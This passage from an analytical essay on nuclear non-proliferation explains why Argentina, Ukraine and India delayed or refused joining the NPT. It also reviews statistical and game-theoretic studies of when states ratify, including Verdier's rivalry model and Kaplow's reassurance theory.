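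The joint agency made inspections politically acceptable to both countries. Carasales thought that neither would have admitted inspectors sent by its former rival alone, but that both could accept an agency that belonged to them jointly. Other governments were not satisfied, because they could not tell whether the inspections were thorough, and in theory the two countries could have used the agency to hide a joint weapons project. The agreement with the IAEA addressed this objection by letting a third party check.

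*The Denuclearization of Brazil and Argentina* (Goldemberg, Alvim and Mafra, 2018) describes the arrangement as a commitment that took the place of the NPT, because both countries considered the treaty discriminatory. At first neither government saw it as a step towards joining. The arrangement gave Brazil and Argentina the information they most needed about each other without requiring either to accept the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

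### Why Argentina joined in 1995

By 1994 Argentina would have given up very little by joining the NPT, because its agreements with Brazil, the IAEA and the other Latin American states already went further than the treaty. Menem sent the treaty to Congress in July 1994, Congress approved it in December with little resistance, and Argentina acceded on 10 February 1995. According to Carasales, the move surprised most observers because the government had never said that its new policy would lead to joining the NPT.

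Carasales thought that the NPT had the same defects as in 1968, but that staying outside it had become harder to defend. Nearly every country had joined, and the few important absentees mostly had security reasons that Argentina could not claim. Refusing to join would also have cast doubt on everything else Argentina had signed. Brazil had accepted the same obligations as Argentina, but concluded that they made the NPT unnecessary and at first stayed out. It acceded on 18 September 1998. Carasales thought it had no real alternative once Argentina had joined.

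Carasales describes the consequences of Argentina's isolation as "more and more onerous", especially as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates the main exporters' rules, tightened its restrictions. But he warns against overstating outside pressure. For years Argentina had found other suppliers or made the restricted items itself. By the early 1990s it could no longer afford its nuclear programme on the old scale, so it was less able to get round the restrictions but also needed fewer imports. Carasales gives most weight to Menem's decision to align Argentina with the United States, for which non-proliferation was a priority. It would have been odd to keep opposing the treaty after that decision.

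John Redick, an American specialist on the two programmes, came to a similar view in *Nuclear Illusions*, a 1995 paper for the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington. He argued that export restrictions made the programmes slower and more expensive, but also strengthened nationalists who said advanced countries were trying to hold Latin America back. The hope of foreign investment and technology did more than the restrictions to encourage people in both countries who wanted to change policy. Argentina's government had such hopes, which Carasales later judged too optimistic.

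These accounts make it hard to treat Argentina's accession as the moment when it stopped waiting. Fear of a Brazilian bomb may well explain why it kept its options open in the 1970s and early 1980s. Binding inspections settled that concern between 1990 and 1992, though the two governments may have trusted each other earlier. If Argentina had been waiting only to learn what Brazil would do, it could have joined the NPT two or three years earlier. Opinion was also divided on giving up the option at all. In a May 1996 poll of more than 1,000 people in and around Buenos Aires, 40 per cent supported the government's decision, but 38 per cent thought Argentina should have kept its freedom of action.

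### Ukraine and the Soviet weapons

When the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, it left nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Russia took over the Soviet Union's status as a nuclear-weapon state. The United States and Russia expected the other three to give up their weapons and join the NPT as non-nuclear-weapon states. In a protocol signed in Lisbon in May 1992, all three promised to do so in the shortest possible time.

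Ukraine took two and a half years to join the NPT. It had committed to becoming non-nuclear, but after independence its leaders grew more cautious and began to claim ownership of the weapons, arguing that Ukraine, like Russia, was a legal successor of the Soviet Union. In November 1993 the Ukrainian parliament declared that the country was not bound by its promise to join the treaty.

Mariana Budjeryn, a historian of the post-Soviet arsenals, argues in the Arms Control Association's *Ukraine's Nuclear Predicament and the Nonproliferation Regime* that Ukraine's claim to the weapons began mainly as a challenge to Russia's privileged position. Budjeryn disputes the usual explanation, that Ukraine claimed them to get a lot in return for giving them up. Accepting that Russia alone had inherited the weapons would have meant conceding that the two new states were not equals, which was awkward because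 Russia had until recently governed Ukraine.

Ukraine claimed to own nuclear weapons it had not built, a position that fitted neither of the NPT's two categories, nuclear-weapon states and non-nuclear-weapon states. Budjeryn's *The Power of the NPT*, a summary of research in Ukrainian, Belarusian and Kazakh archives, notes that nobody objected when the new states inherited Soviet tanks and aircraft. Because nuclear weapons fell under different rules, Ukrainian politicians who wanted to keep them had to justify themselves, while American and Russian threats of isolation seemed legitimate. Budjeryn accepts that pressure from the two powers, American money and Ukraine's economic crisis also mattered, and that it is difficult to separate the treaty's influence from that of the states enforcing it.

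Ukraine also lacked full control over the weapons, so keeping them did not give it a working deterrent. With more time and money, it might have acquired one. The weapons were therefore more useful to Ukraine in negotiations than in a war.

### What Ukraine's delay won

On 14 January 1994 the presidents of Ukraine, Russia and the United States signed a statement in Moscow that settled most of the terms. Ukraine would send all the strategic warheads on its territory to Russia for elimination. In return it would receive security assurances, American help with dismantling missiles, silos and bombers, and compensation for the uranium in the warheads. The compensation mattered because Ukraine was in a deep economic crisis and had several nuclear power stations. The head of the Russian delegation to earlier talks, in recollections published by the National Security Archive, lists turning warhead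 material into fuel for those stations as one of the problems the two sides had to settle.

The assurances took longer. According to Shymanska's study of the negotiations, Ukraine wanted France and China to take part, but both refused. On 5 December 1994 Ukraine, Russia, the United States and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum, and Ukraine acceded to the NPT the same day. The memorandum's full title refers to "security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession" (Budjeryn 2018, *Security for Disarmament*). The other signatories promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force or economic coercion against it, but they did not promise to defend it.

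It is uncertain how much of this Ukraine gained by delaying. Belarus, which gave up its weapons without much argument and joined the NPT in July 1993, received similar assurances in Budapest, as did Kazakhstan, which joined in February 1994. Ukraine's resistance may have won those assurances for all three, or the United States and Russia might have offered them to any state in that position. The link between delay and compensation is more convincing, because Ukraine withheld the strategic warheads until the parties had agreed on payment for them.

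### Whether the price was enough

The debate over these terms became much sharper after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. Euromaidan Press' *Budapest memorandum* had already complained, 23 years after the signing, that Western governments wanted a non-nuclear Ukraine and had less regard for its security. The Kyiv Independent's *30 years ago today, Ukraine traded nuclear arms for security assurances* (2024) called the exchange a decision that "still haunts Kyiv".

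Critics sometimes conflate the complaint that Ukraine should have kept the weapons with the complaint that it should have refused to give them up without a firmer promise. The first is plausible only if Ukraine could have gained control of the weapons, maintained them during an economic collapse, and withstood the hostility of both Washington and Moscow. The second is more plausible because the assurances contained no means of enforcement. However, there is little sign that the United States was willing to offer a binding guarantee, and another year of refusal might have lost Ukraine the aid and better relations with the West that it gained in 1994.

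Ukraine would not have learned what it most needed to know by waiting a little longer. The value of the assurances depended on how Russia would behave decades later, which no event in 1995 or 1996 could have settled. Russia seized Crimea in 2014, twenty years after Ukraine joined the treaty and long after the warheads were gone. Such uncertainty could justify demanding more or refusing to join, but not a short delay.

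### Three different gaps between decision and accession

All three states had decided what to do about nuclear weapons before they joined, but the time between deciding and joining varied considerably.

| State | What settled the question | Accession | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | De Klerk's order to end the programme, November 1989 | July 1991 | 20 months |
| Argentina | Treaty with Brazil creating ABACC, July 1991 | February 1995 | 3 years 6 months |
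| Ukraine | Statement signed in Moscow, January 1994 | December 1994 | Under 11 months |

South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty after its weapons programme had ended. It used the time in between to destroy evidence of the programme and persuade its neighbours to join, not to keep a nuclear option open. This is consistent with some statistical studies, which suggest that states mostly join once they have lost interest in weapons.

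Argentina's interval was the longest, although it had the least to dismantle. Joining brought no new inspections and took away no freedom that Argentina still had, so the government had little reason to hurry until Menem's foreign policy gave it one. Ukraine moved fastest after the terms were agreed, because it had been withholding the one thing the other parties wanted. Of the three, it is the clearest case of delay as bargaining. South Africa also bargained but gained less, and Argentina got no better terms from the NPT's members than it could have had in 1970.

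Argentina and Brazil did not just wait for information about each other but produced it, by opening their plants to each other and then to inspectors. The simple option model leaves this out. Argentina would have learned less about Brazil by joining the NPT alone, since its membership would not have opened any Brazilian plants. The two countries could have obtained similar information by joining together in the 1970s, but neither was then willing to accept the treaty's inspections, and each could cite the other's absence as a reason to stay out.

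## India outside the treaty, 1968 to 2026

Argentina could give up its nuclear option once inspectors were able to confirm that Brazil was doing the same. India could not expect the same of China, which had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 1964. The NPT allowed China to keep its weapons, but India could join only by promising never to build any. India refused in 1968 and has stayed outside since.

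### Why India refused

China's nuclear test forced India to debate openly for the first time whether to build a bomb, according to a paper from the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation. In November 1964 K. R. Narayanan, head of the foreign ministry's China division, argued that India had no real alternative to making its own nuclear weapons. His superiors rejected the idea, as Joshi (2017) shows in *Waiting for the Bomb*, a study based on Indian archives.

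India at first wanted a treaty that would bind the nuclear powers as well as everyone else, and in 1965 it joined seven other non-aligned states in calling for one. During the negotiations, the Indian delegate Chagla said in Geneva that India would sign a balanced text. He objected that the draft imposed inspections only on states without nuclear weapons and denied them peaceful nuclear explosions, according to NonPro Archive's *Pages 175-176 from rg 0380 ud-wx-1343-q container 3* (2023).

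Indian governments have also blamed a lack of security guarantees for India's refusal to sign the treaty. After the 1998 tests, Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee's government told parliament in a paper, *Evolution of India's Nuclear Policy*, that India had sought guarantees from the major nuclear powers in the 1960s and been refused. The government said this was "when and why" India made clear that it could not sign.

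Documents from 1968 cast doubt on this account. L. K. Jha, the prime minister's secretary, had visited Moscow, London and Washington in the spring of 1967 to discuss guarantees. But a year later Prime Minister Indira Gandhi told Canada's high commissioner that she had sent Jha only to find out what her predecessor had discussed there, and that India would not depend on promises because people broke them too often. The American embassy reported the conversation in *NPT Canadians Continue Efforts to Enlist Indian Adherence* (1968). She may have been playing down a failed mission. However, in *Note from Ambassador M.A. Husain, 'NPT and Security Assurances'* (1968), Husain advised the government not to make too much of the Chinese threat, partly because the nuclear powers might respond by offering India better assurances, which a government that badly wanted a guarantee would have welcomed.

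India also complained that the treaty did nothing to stop the nuclear powers from building more weapons. Husain called this complaint "purely tactical" and thought it carried little conviction. P. N. Haksar, one of Gandhi's closest advisers, took disarmament more seriously. In *Telegram from P.N. Haksar, 'Instructions to India's Representative to UN'* (1968), he wrote that refusing to sign would be a protest against the arms race, and "not simply a matter of our keeping the so-called options open". Yet he also told the delegation to vote for any improvements on disarmament and then explain that they did not go far enough, adding that "it is safe to predict that they will not".

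In *NPT@50*, Kumar (2020) concludes from these papers that India had decided not to sign before the United States and the Soviet Union presented their joint draft in March 1968. The papers date from April, so they show only that the government had decided by then. Canadian diplomats had been fairly confident until mid-March that India would sign. On 12 June the General Assembly endorsed the treaty by 95 votes to 4, and India was one of 21 states that abstained.

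Gandhi gave the Canadians a simpler reason. With Pakistan "lurking on the sidelines" and China behind India, she saw no alternative but to "keep open her option on the production of nuclear weapons", according to an American cable quoted by Varadarajan (2008). Vikram Sarabhai, who headed the atomic energy programme, had likewise told the American defence secretary in April 1967 that India was "reluctant to give up the option of building the bomb" if disarmament was not the next step, according to the Indian magazine Frontline. The historian Jayita Sarkar supports this explanation in the article *The Making of a Non-Aligned Nuclear Power*, finding that India's regional insecurity and its tensions with Washington were too great for it to sign.

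### An option India could not yet use

India had not decided to build a bomb when it refused the treaty. In his instructions to the delegation, Haksar called nuclear weapons "neither necessary nor desirable" for India, and in 1970 the Department of Atomic Energy also advised against a strategic nuclear force. A 2016 article in *The National Interest* claimed that India had decided to build a bomb, citing a paper from Haksar's files that called for nuclear-armed submarines. Joshi argues convincingly that Haksar did not write the paper, which has no signature, date or security classification and seems to be part of somebody's unpublished book.

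India could not have built a weapon quickly. Homi Bhabha, the founder of the nuclear programme, spoke in 1962 of making one in eighteen months, but by March 1965 his estimate was about five years. In April 1968 a foreign ministry official confided to a Canadian diplomat that he had looked for a nuclear programme that could soon be diverted to weapons and had found none. Other governments thought India was further ahead. The foreign secretary, C. S. Jha, wrote in 1966 that he saw no reason to correct them, because their exaggerated view might help India in Asia and Africa.

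At this stage India fits the option model fairly well. Its leaders did not know how China would behave once it had an arsenal, whether the superpowers would disarm, or how soon India could produce a weapon. Meanwhile the danger seemed tolerable. L. K. Jha thought in 1967 that China would probably not use nuclear weapons even in a full-scale war with India, because neither superpower could stand by and let China win.

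Husain did not regard the refusal as final either. He wanted the atomic energy department to look for useful changes to the treaty's provisions on peaceful nuclear energy, in case India had to sign "at some future uncertain date".

### What the open option cost

On 5 April 1968 Gandhi warned parliament that refusing to sign the treaty might mean "the stoppage of aid". India's main loss of nuclear supplies came only after it tested a device in May 1974. India called the explosion peaceful, although Husain had written six years earlier that the distinction between peaceful and military explosions was "scientifically untenable".

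The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and in the late 1970s the United States stopped providing fuel for the power station it had helped to build at Tarapur. *From Existential to Minimum Deterrence* (Kampani, 1998) reports that India had planned to have 10,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 1980 but had 1,800 in 1998, which supplied about 2 per cent of the country's electricity. The loss of foreign help was only one cause. The civilian programme also suffered from rising costs, technical failures and safety problems, and from 1984 Indian governments refused to fund its later stages.

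India's 1974 nuclear test probably did more to cut it off from foreign nuclear suppliers than its refusal to sign the treaty did. Canada still signed a nuclear agreement in 1976 with Argentina, which was also outside the treaty but had not tested. Keeping the nuclear option open did India fairly little harm until the test showed that it could build a device.

The 1974 device was not a usable weapon. It took about two years to assemble, and only a transport aircraft could have carried it. India did not test again for 24 years, and successive governments described their policy as safeguarding "India's nuclear option". The historian George Perkovich, who wrote *India's Nuclear Bomb*, called this "non-weaponized deterrence", meaning that India had the parts and skills to assemble weapons at short notice but had not done so.

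Kampani reached a different conclusion from information that emerged after the 1998 tests. Indian scientists had begun making plutonium cores soon after the 1974 test. According to the defence analyst K. Subrahmanyam, Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi authorised them in 1988 to turn the devices into usable weapons. The air force had adapted aircraft to carry them by 1989, and India had a small secret arsenal by 1990. If this is right, India used its option to build weapons about ten years before it admitted doing so. It still kept open the choice of whether to test again and declare itself a nuclear power.

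### The window narrows

In May 1995 the NPT's members extended the treaty indefinitely. Until then Indian leaders could hope that the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states would end with the treaty's first term. In January 1996 Arundhati Ghose, India's ambassador to the disarmament talks in Geneva, complained that the extension had legitimised the nuclear weapons of a few states for the foreseeable future (United Nations, *Disarmament Conference Hears Further Calls for Rapid Conclusion of Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty*, 1996).

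The Geneva talks were about a treaty to ban all nuclear tests, a goal India had supported for decades. Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru had called for a halt to testing in 1954. In June 1974, a month after India's own test, Indira Gandhi told the American ambassador that India would support a ban that included everybody and did not discriminate, according to the U.S. Embassy in New Delhi's *Meeting with Prime Minister, June 19, 1974* (1974). India also co-sponsored a United Nations resolution in favour of a ban, which may have seemed a safe gesture at the time. A speaker in a discussion published as Outlook India's *The Pralay Mythology* recalled the foreign secretary of the day saying there would be no treaty for at least a decade.

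Negotiations on a comprehensive nuclear test ban began in January 1994. *India and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (Mistry 1998) finds that India was enthusiastic at first and worried mostly about technical matters, such as how to verify the ban. After the NPT's extension, India also demanded that the nuclear powers commit to a timetable for disarmament and that the ban cover laboratory tests that produce no nuclear explosion, which those powers could use to improve their weapons. Many non-aligned states supported these demands, but most of them later signed the treaty even though the demands had not been met.

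In March 1996 India's foreign secretary told the conference that India did not believe nuclear weapons were essential to its security. On 20 June Ghose announced that India would not sign the treaty, citing national security (Outlook India, *In Isolation Ward Again*, 1996). She said that India could not accept restraints on its capability while other countries kept their nuclear weapons (United Nations, *Disagreement Remains on Key Issues in Nuclear Test-Ban Talks*, 1996). India's security had changed little since March, but the May elections had brought in a weak minority coalition, and Mistry thinks it gained from opposing a treaty that was unpopular at home.

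Other governments then tried to make it harder for India to stay out. On 28 June the negotiators added a clause under which the treaty would enter into force only after 44 named states with nuclear reactors, including India, had ratified it. India objected most strongly to this clause. Indian officials saw it as an attempt to force a sovereign state into a treaty and feared it might lead to sanctions. The clause also allowed India to keep the treaty from taking effect by staying out.

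India blocked the text in Geneva on 20 August. RFE/RL (1996) reported that the American negotiator, Stephen Ledogar, called India insincere and said it opposed the treaty only to preserve its nuclear option. When the General Assembly adopted the treaty anyway on 10 September, India declared that it would not sign, "not now, not later".

The Indian government's later account largely supports Ledogar. In its 1998 paper, the government said its "primary reason" for refusing the test ban was to safeguard its nuclear option, because the ban would have held India's nuclear potential at "an unacceptably low level". It also cited the lack of progress on disarmament.

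### Did the closing window prompt the tests?

India tested three devices on 11 May 1998 and two more on 13 May. That autumn Jaswant Singh, Vajpayee's adviser on defence and foreign affairs, defended the decision in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998). He called the NPT's extension a watershed and wrote that by 1996 India's options "had narrowed critically". He thought India could have lived with an unused nuclear option if the world had not formally legitimised the weapons of five states. But India probably already had a secret arsenal by 1990, which would mean it had exercised the option without declaring it.

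The earlier numerical example shows how a deadline could have this effect. Suppose a state that would have waited can no longer do so. Joining is worth 50 and building is worth 120*p* − 20, where *p* is the probability that the weapon will prove valuable, so the state builds if *p* is above about 0.58 and joins if it is lower. The deadline therefore brings some hesitant states into the treaty and leads others to build.

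Some evidence suggests this happened in India. Kampani reports that Prime Minister Narasimha Rao's Congress government authorised tests in the winter of 1995, a few months after the NPT's extension and during the test-ban talks, but did not carry them out. Indian strategists argued in those years that the country should test before the political opportunity disappeared. They also pointed out that the scientists who designed the weapons would retire or leave, and that their successors needed proven designs to build on.

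India's behaviour after the tests also fits this explanation. It announced a moratorium on testing almost at once. In September 1998 Vajpayee told the United Nations that India wanted to conclude talks on joining the test ban so that it would not delay the treaty's entry into force beyond September 1999. The treaty had not changed since India rejected it for good two years earlier, but India now had its test data. According to the government's 1998 paper, the data would let scientists simulate new designs on computers, and so gave India less reason to test again. The offer may also have been an attempt to soften the foreign reaction.

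Other evidence suggests that the closing window was more a justification for testing than a cause. The test ban could not enter into force without India, and even if it had, it would not have bound India, so the deadline was political rather than legal. India had also planned a test in 1982 or 1983, long before any window was closing. The coalition that governed from 1996 to 1998 faced the same circumstances as Vajpayee but did not test.

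Vajpayee's Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) had its own reasons to test. *Atal Bihari Vajpayee's Views on India's Nuclear Quest*, published by the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, says he had long believed that India needed nuclear weapons. The party had already decided to test when it first took office in 1996, before the 44-state clause that Singh blames heavily existed. That government lasted only thirteen days, and the scientists needed thirty to prepare.

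Kampani attributes the tests to this ideology, to the BJP's hope of winning a majority, and to its alliance with weapons scientists who wanted money and prestige. He finds no decline in India's security in the 1990s that would explain them. Relations with China had been improving. After testing, India put more effort into gaining recognition as a nuclear power than into arms control with its neighbours. Singh denied that the government had acted to win votes, arguing that one small explosion would have been enough for that. This is a fair point about the number and variety of the tests, but it does not explain why the government held them within two months of taking office.

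The closing window seems to have mattered more in 1995, when it led a government from a different party to prepare for tests, than in 1998. After 1995 any Indian government would have had to consider testing, and the Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* suggests that another one might well have tested sooner or later. The timing of the May 1998 tests had more to do with the election that brought the BJP to power than with the closing window. Still, India might have kept its weapons hidden for longer if the NPT had been extended for another fixed term.

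### When delay became refusal

The longer India stayed outside the NPT, the more it would have had to give up by joining.

| Year | India's nuclear position | What joining would have required |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | No weapons programme | Giving up the right to build weapons and admitting inspectors |
| 1974 | One device tested, but no usable weapon | Also renouncing further explosions of any kind |
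| 1990 | A small secret arsenal | Dismantling the arsenal, probably after disclosing it |
| 1998 | A declared arsenal | Dismantling the arsenal with the whole world watching |

India's position in 1968 counts as waiting because its officials were still undecided about the bomb, could say what worried them, and could imagine signing the treaty one day. By 1990 India had built nuclear weapons, and the treaty's cut-off date prevented it from joining and keeping them. The 1998 paper declared that India was a nuclear-weapon state and that this status was not "for others to grant".

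India could in principle still disarm and join, as South Africa did, but South Africa's main threat had receded and its government expected to lose power to its opponents. Neither was true of India in 1998. Indian governments have said for decades that they would give up nuclear weapons if everyone else did, but none could expect that to happen soon, so this position does not make India's absence a delay in the option model's sense.

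Pakistan and Israel also stayed outside the treaty, but for different reasons. Pakistan refused to join because India did, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*, and it tested on 28 and 30 May 1998, two weeks after India. Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif said that India's leaders had forced him to act, while Vajpayee said that Pakistan's secret preparations had forced India to act, according to Frontline's *From nuclear adventurism to appeasement*. Pakistan's decision therefore depended on India's, much as India's had depended on China's. Israel has never acknowledged having nuclear weapons. It signed the test ban that India and Pakistan rejected, which suggests that it did not need further tests. Joining the NPT, however, would require it to reveal and give up its arsenal. None of the three countries appears to be waiting for news that would lead it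 to join.

### The 2008 exemption

Ten years after the tests, and still outside the NPT, India regained much of the nuclear trade it had lost. The Nuclear Suppliers Group normally requires a buyer from outside the five nuclear-weapon states to accept full-scope safeguards. In 2008 the United States persuaded the group to exempt India. The group decides by consensus, so any member could have blocked the exemption, and several had objected. The US Congress approved a nuclear cooperation agreement with India the same year.

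India could now buy reactors and fuel while keeping its weapons and the plants that supply them. In return it separated its civilian facilities from its military ones, put the civilian ones under IAEA safeguards, and renewed its promise not to test. Opening more plants to inspectors was the larger concession. Some of the other commitments added little, because in 1998 India had already announced a moratorium on testing, claimed strict export controls, and offered to negotiate a ban on producing more material for weapons.

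Critics regard the exemption as a reward for holding out. Brazil and Argentina had put all their nuclear material under safeguards and joined the treaty, while India obtained similar access to trade without doing either. In *Rebuilding nuclear credibility through fair energy access*, Batool reports the objection that the exemption blurred the line between nuclear-armed and other states and weakened the group's commitment to equal standards. Kampani wrote in 1998 that Indian advocates of testing wanted a "grand nuclear bargain" with Washington, in which India would accept limits on its weapons programme in return for tacit recognition and access to technology. The exemption resembles that bargain closely enough to encourage other governments to hold out.

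However, India's strategy was a very slow way to get nuclear supplies. India waited 34 years after its first test, and at the 4 per cent interest rate used earlier, a benefit delayed that long is worth only about a quarter of the same benefit beginning at once. Few states could count on the same outcome. The United States wanted a closer partnership with India, and Pakistan, which had also tested and stayed outside the treaty, received no such exemption.

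Supporters see the exemption as a way to bind a state that would never join. Refusing to trade with India for another thirty years would probably not have made it disarm, whereas the exemption put more of its civilian plants under inspection and gave it something to lose by testing again. But the inspections do not limit India's arsenal, and importing fuel for civilian reactors can free more of India's own uranium for weapons.

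Much of the disagreement depends on whether India might have joined the treaty without the exemption. If so, the exemption removed one of its main reasons to join. The history since 1990 makes it unlikely that India would have joined, so the argument for binding India is stronger where India alone is concerned. The critics have a better case about other countries, because an undecided government may conclude that suppliers will eventually relax their rules for a state that is important enough.

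In 2026 India remains outside both the treaty and the suppliers' group. It applied to join the group in 2016, and China blocked the application. The United States renewed its support for India's membership in 2023, but Batool, a researcher at an institute in Islamabad, reports that China is still opposed. Pakistan also wants to join, and its record of illicit nuclear transfers still troubles some members. India can buy from most of the world's nuclear exporters but has no vote on the rules they follow.

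## Statistical studies, and the ozone and landmine treaties

The countries described so far are unusual, since most states had no nuclear programme to give up and many joined the NPT within a few years of its opening. A history of the latecomers alone cannot show whether rivalry or wealth delayed them, because some early members also had dangerous neighbours and rich economies. Political scientists have therefore compared almost all the world's states. Economists have done similar work on the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer.

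### Who joined early and who joined late

Way and Sasikumar (2004), in the working paper *Leaders and Laggards*, asked when and why countries join the NPT. They examined economic, security and other political motives, and how these combine, as O'Mahoney describes. For example, a defence pact may matter more to a state in a dangerous region than to one with peaceful neighbours, and high energy needs may matter more to an industrialised country.

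Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, started from a formal model of two rival states, where *z* is the intensity of the rivalry and *c* is the cost of building a bomb. If only one state builds a bomb, it gains *z* − *c* and its rival loses *z*. If both build, their arsenals cancel out and each loses *c*. If neither builds, both get 0. When *z* is larger than *c*, each state does better by building a bomb, whether or not its rival builds one, but both are better off if neither builds than if both do.

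The superpowers can change this by offering a payment *a* to a state that joins the treaty and complies, and by imposing a sanction *d* on one that refuses. The state then joins if

*a* ≥ *z* − *c* − *d*.

If the rivalry is 10, the building cost is 4 and the sanction is 3, the superpowers must pay at least 3. If they stop sanctioning non-members, they must pay at least 6.

They must also stop members from cheating. If a cheat escapes detection with probability *q*, and the superpowers pay no more than they have to, the penalty for a cheat they catch must be at least

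*q*(*z* − *c*)/(1 − *q*) + *d*.

In the example, a penalty of 9 is needed if inspectors miss half of all cheats, and 27 if they miss four in five. Poor inspections therefore make it harder to bring a state into the treaty and keep it honest.

Verdier shows that the superpowers do best by treating states differently according to how strong their rivalries are. States with weak rivalries join on the treaty's own terms, and those with stronger rivalries get something extra, usually a security guarantee. The superpowers exclude and punish the states with the strongest rivalries, because those states would demand too much to join. A single offer generous enough for the most reluctant state would give all the others more than they needed, and separate deals with every state would take too much negotiating.

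Players in this model know the rivalry and the costs from the start and learn nothing new, so a state joins late because the offer or its circumstances have changed. The model can therefore explain a long delay without any option value of waiting.

Verdier tested some of its predictions with event history analysis, which follows countries year by year and estimates what makes those that have not yet ratified more or less likely to do so in a given year. The main data run to 2002 and cover 157 countries, 151 of which ratified. They exclude the five nuclear-weapon states.

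| Characteristic | Change in the yearly chance of ratifying |
|---|---|
| Long-running military rivalry | −41% |
| Defence guarantee from a superpower | +71% |
| Membership of the Rio Pact | −57% |
| Income per person one standard deviation above the mean | −35% |
| Population one standard deviation above the mean | −23% |
| American aid per person one standard deviation above the mean | +4% |
| The years 1991–2002 | +131% |

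Suppose a country with neither a rival nor a guarantee has a 10 per cent chance of ratifying each year, and so takes ten years on average. A rivalry would lower that chance to 5.9 per cent and lengthen the average wait to about seventeen years. A guarantee would raise the chance to about 17 per cent and shorten the wait to about six years.

The Rio Pact, which links the United States with Latin America, is an exception. Its members had a formal American guarantee but still joined the nonproliferation treaty more slowly, and Verdier had no ready explanation beyond Latin America's "love-hate relation" with Washington. The cases of Argentina and Brazil suggest another explanation, since both distrusted the nonproliferation treaty as discriminatory and could renounce the bomb through a regional treaty instead.

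The rivalry result fits the option model, since a state with a dangerous neighbour has more reason to keep its choice open, but it fits equally well if the state simply wants the weapon. Only the timing of a state's response to news could distinguish these explanations, and Verdier's measures of rivalry, one of which averages hostile incidents over twenty years, change too slowly to show that timing. They show which states had the most to give up but provide little evidence of what those states were waiting to find out.

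### Pressure or reassurance

According to Verdier, countries ratified at about half the rate between 1977 and 1991 as in the years before and after. He attributes this to the founders having lost much of their power to punish outsiders. The main nuclear exporters disagreed about whom to supply, and their group did not meet for thirteen years. Inspections stayed weak over the same period. In the early 1990s the exporters agreed on stricter rules, inspectors gained new powers, and more states joined.

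The dates are suggestive, but much else changed in 1991. The Cold War ended, South Africa began to dismantle apartheid, and the Soviet Union broke up into new states that had to decide whether to join the treaty for the first time. When Verdier added the variable for 1977–91, he left out the one for the years after the Cold War because the exporters also began cooperating again in those years. The data therefore cannot show whether the exporters' renewed cooperation or the end of the Cold War brought the new members in.

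In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Coe and Vaynman (2015) also give the superpowers a central role. They argue that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to coerce reluctant states, which they could do only because most others complied willingly, and that the willing states benefited from this coercion. They found support for their theory in data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. Hal Brands explains, in a set of reviews introduced by Maddux (2017), *Article Review Forum 68*, that a government is more willing to give up the bomb if it expects the great powers to stop its rivals from getting one.

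Historians have questioned parts of this account. Coe and Vaynman trace the superpowers' cooperation to the trouble that French and Chinese weapons caused inside each alliance. Leopoldo Nuti, a reviewer in Maddux's forum, puts more weight on Soviet fears about West Germany and on the point when each superpower became able to destroy the other, which gave both an interest in a stable Europe. O'Mahoney objects that such theories treat a government's interest in non-proliferation as more constant than it was. He adds that they leave out Canada, which was neither a superpower nor a nuclear-weapon state but did much to bring in Italy and South Korea.

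If Coe and Vaynman are right, the value of membership depends partly on relations between the great powers. In January 2026 the Quincy Institute, a Washington research organisation, warned that great-power rivalry was eroding the cooperation the treaty had relied on, and that other states were under growing pressure to seek their own weapons. Under those conditions, a state outside a restraint treaty would have more reason to delay joining, because it could no longer count on anyone to restrain its neighbours.

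In *Membership*, a chapter of *Signing Away the Bomb*, Kaplow (2022) argues that scholars have overstated the role of American pressure, which does not explain well why membership grew faster at some times than at others. Kaplow proposes instead that states are reluctant to give up nuclear weapons unless they expect others to do the same. They look for signs that the treaty works, such as how many states have joined, how strict inspections are, whether anyone punishes violations and how well members have cooperated before. The chapter tests this on membership data and archival papers from Australia and Switzerland. An earlier working paper, Kaplow (2014), applies the same reasoning to states already inside the treaty, which use one another's compliance records to judge what to expect.

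In this theory, states learn about one another's promises rather than about the weapon. That would explain why Switzerland declared in 1969 that its parliament would not consider the treaty until enough other states had joined. The theory also implies that strict treaties can attract more members than lax ones, contrary to a common assumption. A government that dislikes having inspectors in its own plants may still be more willing to join if they also visit its neighbour's.

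Verdier's results offer mixed support. The total number of members had no noticeable effect on the rate of ratification in his main estimate, and a slightly negative effect in three others. But the total is a poor test of whether a larger membership reassures countries, because it can only rise while the countries still outside become harder to persuade. Countries did tend to join faster when their neighbours had ratified, though the evidence is statistically weak. A country is also more likely to wait for its neighbours than for a high total, since Argentina, for example, cared a great deal about what Brazil did but had little reason to care about Fiji.

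### Did members restrain themselves, or had they already decided?

Members of the NPT have pursued nuclear weapons less often than non-members. That alone does not show that the treaty restrained them, because states that did not want weapons had the least reason to stay out.

An invented example shows how misleading the comparison can be. Of 100 states, 10 are interested in the bomb and 90 are not. Two of the interested states and 80 of the others join the treaty. Half of the interested states then start a weapons programme, among members and non-members alike, so the treaty has no effect.

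| | States | Weapons programmes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 82 | 1 | 1.2% |
| Non-members | 18 | 4 | 22.2% |

Non-members are eighteen times as likely as members to have a nuclear weapons programme, but a researcher who could not observe each state's interest in the bomb might miss the selection effect and attribute the whole difference to the treaty.

There is good evidence that something like this happened. Verdier's results for joining resemble earlier findings about which states seek nuclear weapons, and he suggests that the two decisions "can be viewed as one and the same". In *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment*, Fuhrmann and Li studied when the 109 eligible states ratified treaties that create regional nuclear-weapon-free zones. States with military conflicts or nuclear-related resources, which might lead them to seek the bomb, were less likely to ratify.

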